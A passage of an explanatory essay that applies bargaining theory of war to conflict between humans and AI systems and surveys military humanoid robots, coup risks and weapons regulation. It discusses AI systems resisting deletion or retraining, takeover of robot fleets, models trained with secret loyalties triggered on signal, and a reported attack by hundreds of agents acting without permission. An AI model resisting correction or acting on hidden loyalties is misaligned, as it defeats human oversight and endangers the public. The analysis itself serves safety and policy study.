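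The two sides could be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. Goldstein recognises this and gives reasons why their estimates might differ. AI systems may analyse evidence in ways that people don't. People may be overconfident, because many doubt that an AI could be more than a docile tool. Someone who thinks of AI as only a tool will consider human victory certain and see nobody to bargain with. Bluffing also works better when the other side can't check the claim.

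Fearon's point about overconfidence fits the historical record best. He knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their own military chances because an opponent refused to back down. If people seldom learn from a human opponent's firmness, they may also stay overconfident when a machine refuses to back down.

Robots could make the disagreement worse. They are easier to measure than software, since inspectors can count humanoids and time their batteries, but these measurements don't show whose orders the robots would follow in a war. Suppose the side that controlled the robots would win with probability 0.7. If each side expected to control them, the machines would put p at 0.7 and the humans would put it at 0.3, as in the example above.

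### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two sides that agree on their odds of winning a war may still fight if those odds are about to change. Suppose the resources yield 1 in each of three periods. The machines would win a war with probability 0.3 in the first period and 0.8 after that. The winner of a war keeps everything from then on, and fighting causes a one-time loss of 0.1 for the machines and 0.2 for the humans.

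If the humans attack now, they can expect 3 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.9. If they wait, they can get at most 1 in the first period, the full amount available then. In the second period, the machines could fight for the remaining 2 and expect 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5. They will not accept less than that, which leaves at most 0.5 for the humans. Waiting therefore gives the humans at most 1.5 in total, so they do better by attacking.

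In principle, there is a deal that both sides would prefer to an early war, which would give the machines only 3 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the humans took everything in the first period and the two sides then shared equally, the humans would get 2 and the machines 1. But once the machines had become strong, they could expect 1.5 from a war instead of the 1 they had promised to accept. This is a commitment problem, because no court could hold the machines to their promise, and the humans know this in advance.

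In this kind of preventive war, according to Fearon, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect the other side to attack. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power. Russia could have promised not to press its advantage in the Balkans, but nobody would have believed the promise. Fearon doesn't claim that this fear alone caused the war, only that it made Germany more willing to risk war.

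Goldstein expects the power of AI systems to shift in the same way, only faster. Models improve fairly predictably as developers add data and computing power, and companies have a financial reason to keep doing so. Some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may also speed up AI development. Sudden jumps are the most dangerous, because when power shifts gradually, the two sides can adjust a deal step by step.

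Better robots would also shift power towards an AI, by raising its chance of winning and reducing its dependence on human workers. People would therefore lose much of their bargaining power when AI could do without them. Cotra's shorter forecast of when that will be gives people a stronger motive to act early than Lee's does.

However, people could act early without attacking. Germany could not control how many railways Russia built, but for now people build all of the chips and robots that would make an AI stronger, so they could slow down. The comparison with 1914 is closest if they can't slow down because rival companies and governments each fear that the others will continue.

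Some disputes would be over things that make one side stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because Stalin could have used them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Goldstein thinks an off switch would raise the same difficulty. An AI that agreed to one would become weaker, and would then have to trust people not to use their new advantage. Giving AI systems a right to improve themselves would shift power the other way. An off switch also can't be divided between the two sides, but Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are commitment problems too. The two sides could draw lots for the switch, for example, but each would have to trust the other to accept the result if it lost.

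A large advantage for whoever strikes first can also prevent a lasting deal. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a shoot-out, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose the machines would win with probability 0.8 if they struck first, but only 0.4 if the humans did. The machines would need a share of at least 0.7 to hold back, and the humans would leave them no more than 0.6. Taking over a fleet of robots through its update channel would probably give such an advantage, because it works best before the owners know about the flaw it exploits. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages in human history have mostly narrowed the range of possible deals and made other problems worse, seldom eliminating the range entirely.

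### Keeping a war limited

Even after fighting has begun, both sides may want to limit it. Goldstein describes this as a "stag hunt", a game in which each player does best by doing what the other does. If both sides limit the war, each gets a payoff of 0.4. If both wage total war, each gets 0.1. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

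The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people form such expectations using focal points, solutions that stand out to everyone. When people are offered a prize if they all name the same positive number without talking to each other, they tend to choose 1. In war, coastlines, borders, and the line between conventional and nuclear weapons serve as focal points. For example, China and the United States fought each other in Korea but did not attack each other's territory.

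Many of these limits work because both sides have something similar to lose. An army that spares the enemy's cities hopes the enemy will spare its own. AI systems might have no cities or territory, and no civilians, since any copy might be able to join the fighting. Goldstein adds that their data centres may be inside human cities, where people could not attack them without killing other people. His claim that nuclear weapons might not be especially threatening to AI is less convincing. Software running in many places could survive one explosion, but the explosion would destroy the data centre it hit and the power lines around it.

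Writing about surprise attacks, Fearon doubts that a stag hunt would often lead to war between states. If coordination is the only problem, a few parties who can talk to each other should be able to solve it. The same reasoning applies to humans and machines, who could announce which places they would spare. Goldstein mentions one way of doing this, adapted from a 1955 proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard. Each side would publish a "price list" beforehand that matched each human city with a particular group of computers. A lack of focal points would matter most in a sudden war with an opponent that did not communicate, as in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise.

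Humanoid bodies might make AI systems' vulnerability in a war a little more like that of humans. Goldstein suggests that the two sides could agree on weapons limits more easily if AI systems had physical or partly biological bodies, because both sides would then have "literal skin in the game". But an AI that can load a copy of itself into another robot loses only some equipment when one is destroyed. A threat to destroy its robots would be much stronger if it had few of them and could not easily replace them.

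### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein first recommends measuring the military abilities of AI systems better, including through research into how the systems work internally and war games that involve AI. Better measurement would help prevent information failures, but it would not solve commitment problems and could even worsen them. In the three-period example, the humans attack because both sides know the odds exactly. A government that was certain AI would soon be able to defeat it might be more tempted to strike than one that was unsure.

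Measurement would therefore work better combined with his proposal to limit how fast AI improves, and in particular how far AI systems can improve one another. In the example, if the limit kept the machines' later chance of winning to no more than 0.6, waiting could be as good for the humans as attacking, provided that the machines settled for the least they could accept. If the machines instead left the humans no more than a war would, the limit would have to be 0.45. A weak AI might even welcome a limit, since Fearon notes that a rising state can have a reason to restrict its own strength if doing so may prevent an attack. The limit would be harder to keep in place later, when companies could profit from breaking it and the AI might no longer fear an attack.

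The third proposal is to make AI systems more like people, so that the two sides reason in similar ways and have comparable things to protect. Whether human-like machines would make people calmer or more hostile is a question for psychology. Goldstein would clearly separate civilian from military AI, and he considers giving AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica. A territory would create a border where a war could stop, but the machines could also build an army there unseen unless inspectors could visit.

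Finally, AI systems could take part in politics, either as citizens of existing democracies or in a democratic state of their own. Goldstein relies on the "democratic peace", the finding that democracies almost never go to war with each other. All of the evidence for it comes from human societies, which can't quickly create large numbers of new voters. A democracy that admitted AI citizens would have to decide whether a million copies of one system had one vote or a million. If each copy had a vote, people could lose control of their government through an ordinary election.

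He also suggests building AI systems with many different designs, so that they would find it hard to unite against people. This might well prevent a war, but it would also make a settlement harder, because a deal is worth little if the AI systems that sign it can't make the others comply.

### Property and contracts for AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Goldstein and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, begin with the present law, under which an AI system is its owner's property (Salib and Goldstein, 2026). The owner may delete or retrain the system, and the authorities would help the owner if it resisted. A company has good reason to replace even a partly misaligned system, because one that shares more of the company's goals is worth more. The misaligned system has an equally good reason to resist. Threatening to punish it would do little to deter it, since it already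 expects the worst that people can do to it.

They model this as a game in which each side either attacks or ignores the other. An attack by either side aims to disable the other permanently. Shutting down or retraining the AI counts as a human attack.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

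Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. An attacker gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of nothing against a hostile one. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein chose the numbers to illustrate the structure and acknowledge that other structures are possible, including the stag hunt. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

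An obvious remedy would be to give AI systems a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. People could still make them work but would have to treat them less badly. In the example, AIs that obeyed would then get 1,500 and the humans 3,500. This outcome is stable, because the AIs would get only 1,000 by rebelling and the humans would get only 3,000 by leaving them alone. Oddly, kinder humans would be less safe, because AIs that people left alone could gain 5,000 by attacking.

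It is also fragile. If a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such right could keep the peace, because the humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile. That would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring the AIs. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that AI systems would trust a right that requires people to give something up every day, especially while people feared that the AIs were growing stronger.

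Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue, as corporations can. People might then give an AI computing time in return for a cure for a cancer, and both sides would be better off. Salib and Goldstein expect this to keep the peace because a long future of trade would be worth more than anything an attacker could seize now. They don't expect courts to enforce a promise between humans and AIs not to destroy each other, since the side that was destroyed couldn't sue. Unlike the moral case for robot rights, their argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems can suffer.

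In their game, trade would have to add more than 2,000 to each side's peace payoff of 3,000 before attacking a peaceful opponent stopped being the better choice. If nothing else in the table changed, a side that expected an attack would still do better by attacking, because it would get 1,000 instead of nothing. Trade that large would therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. This would be an improvement, since peace could last once both sides expected it, but they would still need a reason to expect it.

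People who deal with each other repeatedly can often keep the peace by punishing anyone who cheats. This fails for Fearon's gunslingers, because the first betrayal kills the victim. Salib and Goldstein's argument therefore works only if trade makes each gunslinger prefer the other alive, even when it is safe to shoot. An AI that expected its owner to replace it within months would have little reason to value decades of trade, so it would probably need protection from deletion as well.

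Trade could also cause the shift in power that makes deals break down. An AI that owned property could lawfully buy computing power, robots and eventually a robot factory. People who expected this might prefer to attack early or cancel the AI's rights. But an AI with property would have something a court could take, so fines and damages might begin to work. Salib and Goldstein see private-law rights as the basis for later imposing legal duties on AI systems, but concede that these rights would still leave many routes to a catastrophic conflict.

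AI companies would probably be the first to object. A company that had spent billions training an AI would have to let the AI keep part of what it earned, while everyone would benefit from the lower risk of war. Salib and Goldstein describe the same imbalance under present law, where a company benefits from shutting down a misaligned AI, but the rest of humanity shares the danger if the AI retaliates.

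### Whether there are two sides to bargain

These arguments all treat humanity and the machines as single parties, which is plainly false of humanity. Fearon also treated states as single parties, although he thought it very important in practice that leaders can enjoy the benefits of a war while others suffer the losses. In the first example, the machines would accept 0.5. If a president would suffer none of the losses from a war and would gain the equivalent of 0.15 by rallying voters against the machines, he would offer at most 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45. The machines would reject that, and the result would be a war that most of his citizens had good reason to avoid. Goldstein mentions this danger, because AI systems that take people's jobs would make convenient scapegoats.

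It is harder to say whether the machines would be one party. Salib and Goldstein argue that millions of copies of the first AGI might act as one if they had the same goals and could coordinate. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face partly supports this, since hundreds of agents worked together without permission. But most of them existed for only a few days, and none could have made a peace agreement that bound the next model.

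Future AI systems might be better than people at making credible promises. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes two AI agents that can each verify the other's commitments, perhaps by inspecting the program that will make its decisions. An agent could commit to accept half if the other does the same, and to fight otherwise. If people could verify such commitments too, an AI might be able to promise credibly not to exploit its later strength, and the preventive war in the three-period example would be unnecessary.

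The same ability creates a new danger. One agent might lock in a demand for 50% while the other locks in a demand for 70%, each hoping that the other will give way, and neither could then back down. The model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that the agents have no private information, so this conflict could occur even without either of Fearon's main causes of war. The model concerns AI systems that bargain with each other, but people could easily suffer in a war between them.

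The bargaining approach offers people little once the machines are far stronger. Suppose p is 0.99 and the machines would lose only 0.005 by going to war. They would demand at least 0.985, which leaves at most 0.015 for the humans. If the machines would lose more than 0.015 by negotiating a deal and guarding against violations, they would do better to fight. Goldstein therefore limits his analysis to AI with roughly human-level power. He notes that bargaining theory isn't needed to explain why a far stronger party harms a weaker one, as when people step on anthills.

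Salib and Goldstein reply that comparative advantage could keep people useful to AI systems that surpassed them at everything. If an AI is a thousand times better than a person at designing chips but only twice as good at repairing pumps, it gains by designing chips and paying people to repair pumps. Both sides can benefit from such trade, but people won't necessarily earn enough to live on. Cheap and capable humanoid robots would weaken the argument most, because they would do the physical work that an AI might otherwise pay people to do.

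Even where the model fits, it explains wars better than it predicts them. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular dispute ends in war depends partly on chance. None of these examples can be used to estimate the probability of war between humans and machines, because their values of p, a and b are invented and nobody knows how to measure the real ones.

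None of this applies to the humanoid robots now on sale. A Unitree G1 owns nothing, has no long-term plans and loses nothing it values when somebody switches it off. The right to sign contracts would be no use to it, because it doesn't want to buy anything. If anything ever bargained with people over humanoid robots, it would probably be an AI system that controlled many of them. Salib and Goldstein consider the AI systems of early 2026 too weak to compete strategically with people.

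## Robot soldiers under human command

A few companies now offer to build humanoids that would fight people on a government's orders. The best-documented attempt is the Phantom, from the San Francisco start-up Foundation Future Industries.

### The Phantom

*March of the Machines* (Campbell, 2026), published in Time, presented the Phantom as a robot for combat support and reconnaissance. According to *Rise of the AI soldiers* (The Independent (Uganda), 2026), a reprint of Time's report with some additions, Foundation's co-founder Mike LeBlanc, who served 14 years in the US Marine Corps, wants the robot to use "any kind of weapon that a human can". During the reporter's visit in late February, a Phantom posed with a revolver, a pistol, a shotgun and a replica rifle, and a Phantom crashed to the floor more than once.

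Foundation says it has $24 million in research contracts with the US Army, Navy and Air Force. These contracts pay for trials and do not commit anyone to buying combat robots, according to 24 Канал's *США планують масово виробляти гуманоїдних роботів, які підуть попереду солдатів*. Foundation did not win all of these contracts itself. It acquired several when it bought Boardwalk Robotics in late 2024, and others came through a research partner, according to IBTimes UK's *Eric Trump-Backed Military Robot Startup Touted $24M Pentagon Deal*. The contracts are better evidence that the armed forces want to study humanoids than that they have chosen Foundation's. A Pentagon spokesman told Time that the department "continues to explore the development of militarized humanoid prototypes" to work alongside soldiers. Foundation was also due to begin tests with a Marine Corps course in which its Phantom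 robots would learn to place explosives on doors.

In February 2026 Foundation sent two Phantoms to Ukraine, at first to support reconnaissance near the front. РБК-Україна's *Роботи вже воюють в Україні* reported that they mostly carried ammunition and food to positions under fire. Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, more modestly described the work as moving objects around, according to Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. Without figures for how many trips the robots completed, the trial shows only that a humanoid can carry something near a front line. InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) called the tests non-combat and said they had shown the need for improvements, including stronger joints and a longer-lasting battery.

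Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027* reports that Pathak expects to start testing weapons on the robots in 2027. In May 2026, Foundation released footage of a Phantom loading a mortar. Duncan (2026), in *Killer robots are on the horizon*, described the robot as moving "gingerly". In November the company said its defence work focused on logistics, but that it would consider armed versions if the US military asked for them.

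Foundation's production forecasts have been far too high. Pathak once planned 10,000 robots in 2026 and another 40,000 in 2027, according to Antena 3's *În doi ani, 50.000 de roboți ar putea înlocui o parte*. By the time he spoke to the Wall Street Journal, Foundation had deployed about ten, and its factory could make 300 to 500 a year. The company then ran short of money. It last paid its employees on 15 October 2026, and in November they learned that their health insurance had ended, according to IBTimes UK's *Crisis at Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup as Workers Lose Health Insurance*. Foundation may not survive until early 2027, when it plans to begin producing its second model.

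### Other armies

Military interest in humanoids extends beyond Foundation. Hiru News' *could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield*, a reprint of a BBC report, mentions a US Army contest for humanoids that could eventually support soldiers in many kinds of tasks. In July 2026 the United States banned most imports of new humanoid models, partly to build a domestic industry that it considers critical to winning wars.

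Much less is public about China and Russia. During a practice assault, the Chinese army sent robot dogs and unmanned ground vehicles ahead of its infantry, according to 24 Канал. China has also published reports on how humanoids might be used in war, according to Thubron's *A Trump-linked startup is sending humanoid robots to the Ukraine battlefield*. Russia's best-known attempt is FEDOR, a humanoid shown firing pistols with both hands in a video that Dmitry Rogozin, then a deputy prime minister, released in 2017. Rogozin denied that Russia was building a Terminator, and two years later the robot flew to the International Space Station. Time reports that both countries are developing the technology for humanoid soldiers but names no Chinese or Russian model. Pathak, who would profit from an arms race, says one is "already happening".

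China and Russia both have a motive to build robot soldiers. Vision of Humanity relays an argument that fighting machines are becoming a demographic necessity, because China's workforce may shrink by at least a quarter by 2050 and Russia has suffered about 1.4 million dead and wounded in Ukraine. But a shortage of young men is a reason to want robots of any shape, and wheeled machines and drones are further developed than humanoids.

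### Fewer dead soldiers

LeBlanc thinks there is a moral duty to send robots to war instead of soldiers. Robots do not tire or panic, and radiation and nerve gas do not harm them the way they harm people. He also expects robots to show more restraint, since stress and fear lead some soldiers to commit war crimes. A soldier who sees movement in a doorway may shoot because waiting could kill him, but a robot's owner can let it wait and risk losing the machine.

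The war in Ukraine partly supports him. Soldiers at the front stay in dugouts because drones attack almost anyone who comes out. Delivering food and ammunition is therefore among the most dangerous jobs, and a robot that does it can save lives. In January 2026 three Russian soldiers surrendered to an armed Ukrainian ground robot, so no Ukrainian soldier had to approach them. But Time also put the war's death toll at about 350,000, at a time when Ukraine was launching up to 9,000 drones a day. Many people still die even though machines do much of the fighting, because each side aims its machines at the other side's people.

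The restraint that LeBlanc expects also depends on the robot understanding what it sees. A person knows at once that a small child running up with open scissors is hardly a threat, but a robot may not. Frightened soldiers also commit only some atrocities. Commanders order others, and a robot without fear or anger would carry out such an order like any other.

### Deterrence and the cost of going to war

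Foundation's founders also claim that robot armies would prevent wars. LeBlanc believes that large humanoid armies would cancel each other out, much as nuclear arsenals do. Pathak has said that many wars would stop before they began if the US military had 100,000 combat robots.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak. Nuclear deterrence works, when it does, because an attacker expects to lose its own cities. LeBlanc also looks forward to battles between humanoids that turn war into an economic contest. An attacker that risked only robots and money would have much less to fear than one facing nuclear retaliation. Pathak told Reuters that a military Phantom costs roughly $300,000, so losing 10,000 of them would cost about $3 billion, which a large state could afford. Pathak's claim is more plausible if the robots deter by making an invasion likely to fail. Strong defences in general would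 deter in the same way, and an army that can hold its own towns with robots may also be able to occupy someone else's.

Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a think tank in Washington, worries about the opposite effect. "The human cost of war sometimes keeps us out of war," she told Time. Fearon's bargaining model illustrates her concern. In the earlier example, the two sides would lose 0.1 and 0.2 by fighting, and the bargaining range ran from 0.5 to 0.8. If robots halved both losses, the range would shrink to between 0.55 and 0.7. A deal would still be possible, because both sides would still lose something by fighting, but a disagreement of only 0.15 about the odds, rather than 0.3, would be enough for no deal to look acceptable to both. New weapons untested in a large war are likely to produce such disagreements.

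Drones provide some evidence about how leaders behave when they can use force without risking their own people. The United States has carried out hundreds of drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, countries it did not invade. This record fits Kavanagh's argument, but nobody can say how many of the strikes happened only because drones were available. Without them, the United States might have sent piloted aircraft or special forces.

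When a country loses an unmanned machine rather than a crew, its leaders can also find it easier to back down. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved strikes in response and then cancelled them, saying that killing about 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But Time describes how the same low stakes could lead to escalation over Taiwan. The US Navy might hesitate to send a crewed ship through a Chinese blockade but be willing to send an unmanned submersible, and China might be more willing to sink it. Each step would seem minor, but together they could bring the two countries much closer to war.

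These are all small uses of force. There is less evidence about full-scale war, and the prospect of heavy casualties does not always prevent one. Russia, for example, invaded Ukraine in 2022 with human soldiers.

Collin Otis, a co-founder of the American company Scout AI, expects unmanned forces to fight each other until one side clearly wins and the other nation surrenders, because he thinks no nation would allow robots to be let loose on its people. But the losing side might refuse to surrender. Ukrainians have kept fighting through years of drone and missile attacks on their cities. The victor would then have to give up its aims or turn its robots on people, which could make the war a catastrophe.

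### When the radio link fails

Foundation says a person will make the final decision whenever a Phantom uses force. Engineers call this keeping a human in the loop. The machine may find a target, but a person must approve the attack. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Both arrangements need a connection between the person and the machine.

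In Ukraine, jamming often breaks the connection between a drone and its pilot. A pilot who loses the video signal usually loses the drone, so Ukrainian engineers have given some drones software that lets them continue and strike on their own. A side whose drones can attack despite jamming gains an advantage, which gives its opponent a reason to automate too. This can happen even if neither side wants autonomous weapons. Kavanagh calls it "a slippery slope", made worse because neither side can see how much the other has automated.

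However, an army can sometimes leave the decision to a human despite jamming. Russia and Ukraine both fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. A humanoid can also stand still when it loses contact, whereas a drone in the air soon has to come down. Waiting would be acceptable for a robot carrying food, but a robot that waited during a gunfight on a staircase would probably be lost. Walls also weaken radio signals, so operators would often lose contact with humanoids inside buildings, where the robots would be most useful.

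The need for speed creates a similar pressure even when the link works. In February 2026 Scout AI gave its software an enemy vehicle's last known location. Seven AI agents then directed ground vehicles and drones to find and destroy it, with no further human involvement. A company's own test is easier than combat, but an army that reacted this fast would have little use for a person who needed half a minute to approve each shot. According to Duncan, Pathak himself can imagine a future of autonomous weapons, so Foundation's present assurance may not last.

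If a robot kills civilians, its programmers and its commander can each blame the other. Drones have already made it hard to establish who decided what. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how involved a person was in a particular attack. A government could also order a massacre and then claim that hackers had taken over its robots. A record of commands would help investigators only if the government could not alter it.

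### Soldiers who cannot refuse

Robot armies could also be dangerous inside the country that owns them. A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election may have to arrest the winner, close the parliament and disperse the crowds. In a human army, his orders pass through generals and captains to thousands of soldiers, any of whom can refuse, delay, warn the victims or go home. Refusal tends to spread, because a soldier risks less if the rest of his unit refuses too. A president who isn't sure the army will obey may therefore never give the order.

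In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. Soldiers' refusal to obey is an unreliable check on their leaders, however. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but other commanders obeyed, and the army killed at least several hundred people.

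Suppose a ruler needs 100,000 soldiers to hold a capital of five million people, or 20 per 1,000 residents, which the US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual gave as a usual minimum. If only one soldier in five would fire on a crowd, the ruler needs an army of 500,000 to get 100,000 who would, and the other 400,000 might resist. With 80,000 robots that could each do a soldier's job, the ruler would need only 20,000 willing soldiers and could choose them for their loyalty. With 100,000 robots, the ruler would not need any willing soldiers.

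Some people would still have to cooperate. Mechanics could refuse to repair the robots, and power workers could cut off their electricity. But a few thousand technicians are easier to bribe or guard than an army, and they don't have to see the people the robots shoot. Robots that repaired each other would remove even this check.

Obedient robots might also protect democracy in some countries. Generals have used their soldiers' obedience to overthrow elected governments, and robots that accepted orders only from lawful civilian authorities would make such a coup harder. The danger from robot soldiers depends on who can command them and whether anyone else can stop them.

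*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, examines how AI could let a small group seize power. Its argument covers AI systems in general, including those that would replace civil servants and military planners, and does not depend on humanoids. The paper describes three risk factors. First, AI systems might be loyal to a particular leader, as when a head of state has an army of robots built to obey only him. Second, they might be secretly loyal to someone else. For example, an executive at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model that an army later installs in its robots. The robots would pass their tests and follow their commanders until the executive gave a signal. Third, a small group might keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup, develop weapons or break into military systems before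 anyone else could respond.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. They want developers to train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. Independent auditors would check the models, training data and code for secret loyalties. They also want security at AI companies to be strong enough to stop even senior executives from tampering with a model.

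Buying robots from several suppliers would limit the damage from one secretly loyal model, just as using separate servers limits the damage from one hijacking. It would protect less against a head of state, who lawfully commands all the forces regardless of who built them. The rule that no one person may direct too many robots is meant to address that case, but it conflicts with how most countries organise their armies. One compromise would let a president command all the robots abroad but require a legislature or a court to approve their use at home. The robots would have to be built so that they could not operate at home without this approval, because a president who was overthrowing the constitution would ignore a written rule.

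A robot that obeys the law could be a better safeguard against a coup than a human soldier, since nobody could frighten it and every unit would refuse an unlawful order together. But in a coup, people often disagree about what the law is. If two politicians both claim to have won the election, the robot has to decide whose orders are lawful or stand aside, and standing aside may help whoever has more human supporters. A model might also reason its way around the rule that it must obey the law. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July wrote that their actions were unethical but carried them out anyway.

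Developers can also write limits into their contracts, but customers may reject them. Anthropic's contract with the US government barred it from using the company's AI to surveil American citizens or to program weapons that kill without human involvement. Time reported that the White House would not accept these terms, and on 28 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies and military contractors to stop doing business with the company. Several of its competitors signed agreements with the government instead.

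No country has a robot force that could carry out a coup, but some officials have looked at using humanoids inside their own country. The San Francisco Standard's *An SF startup is pitching Trump on militarizing humanoid robots* (2025) reported that LeBlanc had talked to a Department of Homeland Security representative about using Phantom robots to patrol the border. *Department of Homeland Security Seeking Humanoid Robots to Patrol Southern Border* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that a year later the department was still only meeting with humanoid companies, and that any contract was some way off.

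### What American rules require

Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, does not require a person to approve a weapon's attack, although press reports, including Time's, often claim that US rules do. The version issued in January 2023 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander might do by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator, and it sets out how the department may develop and use such weapons.

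Developers must test the weapons realistically. A weapon must complete its attacks within the period and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development begins and again before the forces use them. Exceptions include some defences against incoming missiles, where a person supervises but would be too slow to approve each shot. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

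An armed Phantom that waited for an operator to choose each target would usually not need the special review. One that chose its own targets would need the review, but could pass it. The directive is a policy, so the Defense Department can rewrite it without approval from Congress. It also applies only to that department, so Homeland Security could put armed robots on the border without following it.

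### The talks in Geneva

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted states to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026, but they did not begin negotiating one. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. At a review conference in Geneva that ended early on 21 November, its member states gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

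About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Some delegations rejected even the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

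The experts will build on elements of a possible instrument that they agreed on before the conference. Time described a proposal to ban weapons that are inherently unpredictable or that pick out people by biometric data such as their faces, and to limit how long and over what area other autonomous weapons may operate. A person would also have to be able to stop those other weapons at any time. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban all autonomous weapons that target people directly, which would rule out a humanoid that chose whom to shoot.

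Supporters could negotiate elsewhere. In October, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. Working outside the convention, governments banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither ban. If these three also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not cover the countries most likely to build robot armies.

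For now, the existing laws of war apply to robots as they do to other weapons. An attacker must distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The proposed rules would also depend on what a weapon does, not how it looks. They would cover a small drone that chose its own targets but not a humanoid whose operator chose every target.

Even a binding protocol might do little to restrain a ruler who uses robots at home. The convention covers civil wars as well as wars between states, but it excludes riots and other internal disturbances that fall short of armed conflict. It would not normally cover robots that broke up a demonstration after a stolen election. National law and human rights treaties would still protect the demonstrators, but the ruler's own police and courts would have to enforce them.

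## How people react to humanoid robots, and whether psychology could lower the risk

Laws and treaties are meant to restrain the people who command robots, while psychologists mostly study others who have to live with the machines, such as workers, shoppers and neighbours. If fear of robots leads people to smash them or governments to treat every AI system as an enemy, reducing that fear might remove one cause of conflict. This would help only if people react to robots somewhat as they react to a rival group, and if such reactions contribute to large-scale violence. Researchers know a good deal about the reactions but very little about whether they lead to violence.

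### Robots as a rival group

Research on conflict between human groups distinguishes two kinds of threat. People feel realistic threat when they fear losing jobs, safety or resources, and identity threat when they fear losing what makes their group distinct. *The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter by Gray, Yam and colleagues, applies this distinction to machines and points out that people can feel threatened without much objective reason. In a 2015 survey, about 30% of Americans worried that robots would replace workers, but economists disagree about the effect on jobs. Koch and colleagues found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots increased employment by 10%. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points.

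Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, tested whether robots seem more threatening if they can disobey. According to *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (2023), the participants were 176 Americans from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They watched a video of robots performing various tasks. The researchers presented the robots to some participants as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to others as able only to follow commands. The first group rated robots in general as a greater realistic and identity threat, disliked robots more, and was more opposed to robotics research.

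The differences were statistically significant. If the two groups were the same size, each difference must have been at least about 0.3 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a small to medium effect. Perceived threat statistically accounted for the extra hostility, and realistic threat often accounted for more of it than identity threat. But participants reported perceived threat and hostility after the same video, so some may have called robots threatening because they already disliked them.

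This result complicates the case for building robots that refuse unlawful or harmful orders, because the ability to disregard human commands made these viewers more hostile.

A robot's appearance also affects how people react to it. Nijssen, Damen and colleagues (2020) ran three studies with pictures of mechanical robots, humanoids and androids (robots that closely resemble real people). Human-like robots seemed more threatening, largely because they blurred the line between people and machines. Earlier research found the same, making this one of the better-replicated results in the field. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a systematic review, describes a related experiment by Kim and colleagues in which 369 people watched videos of robots serving coffee. They were least willing to use the android, especially when it worked without supervision, and a sense of identity threat helped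 explain their reluctance.

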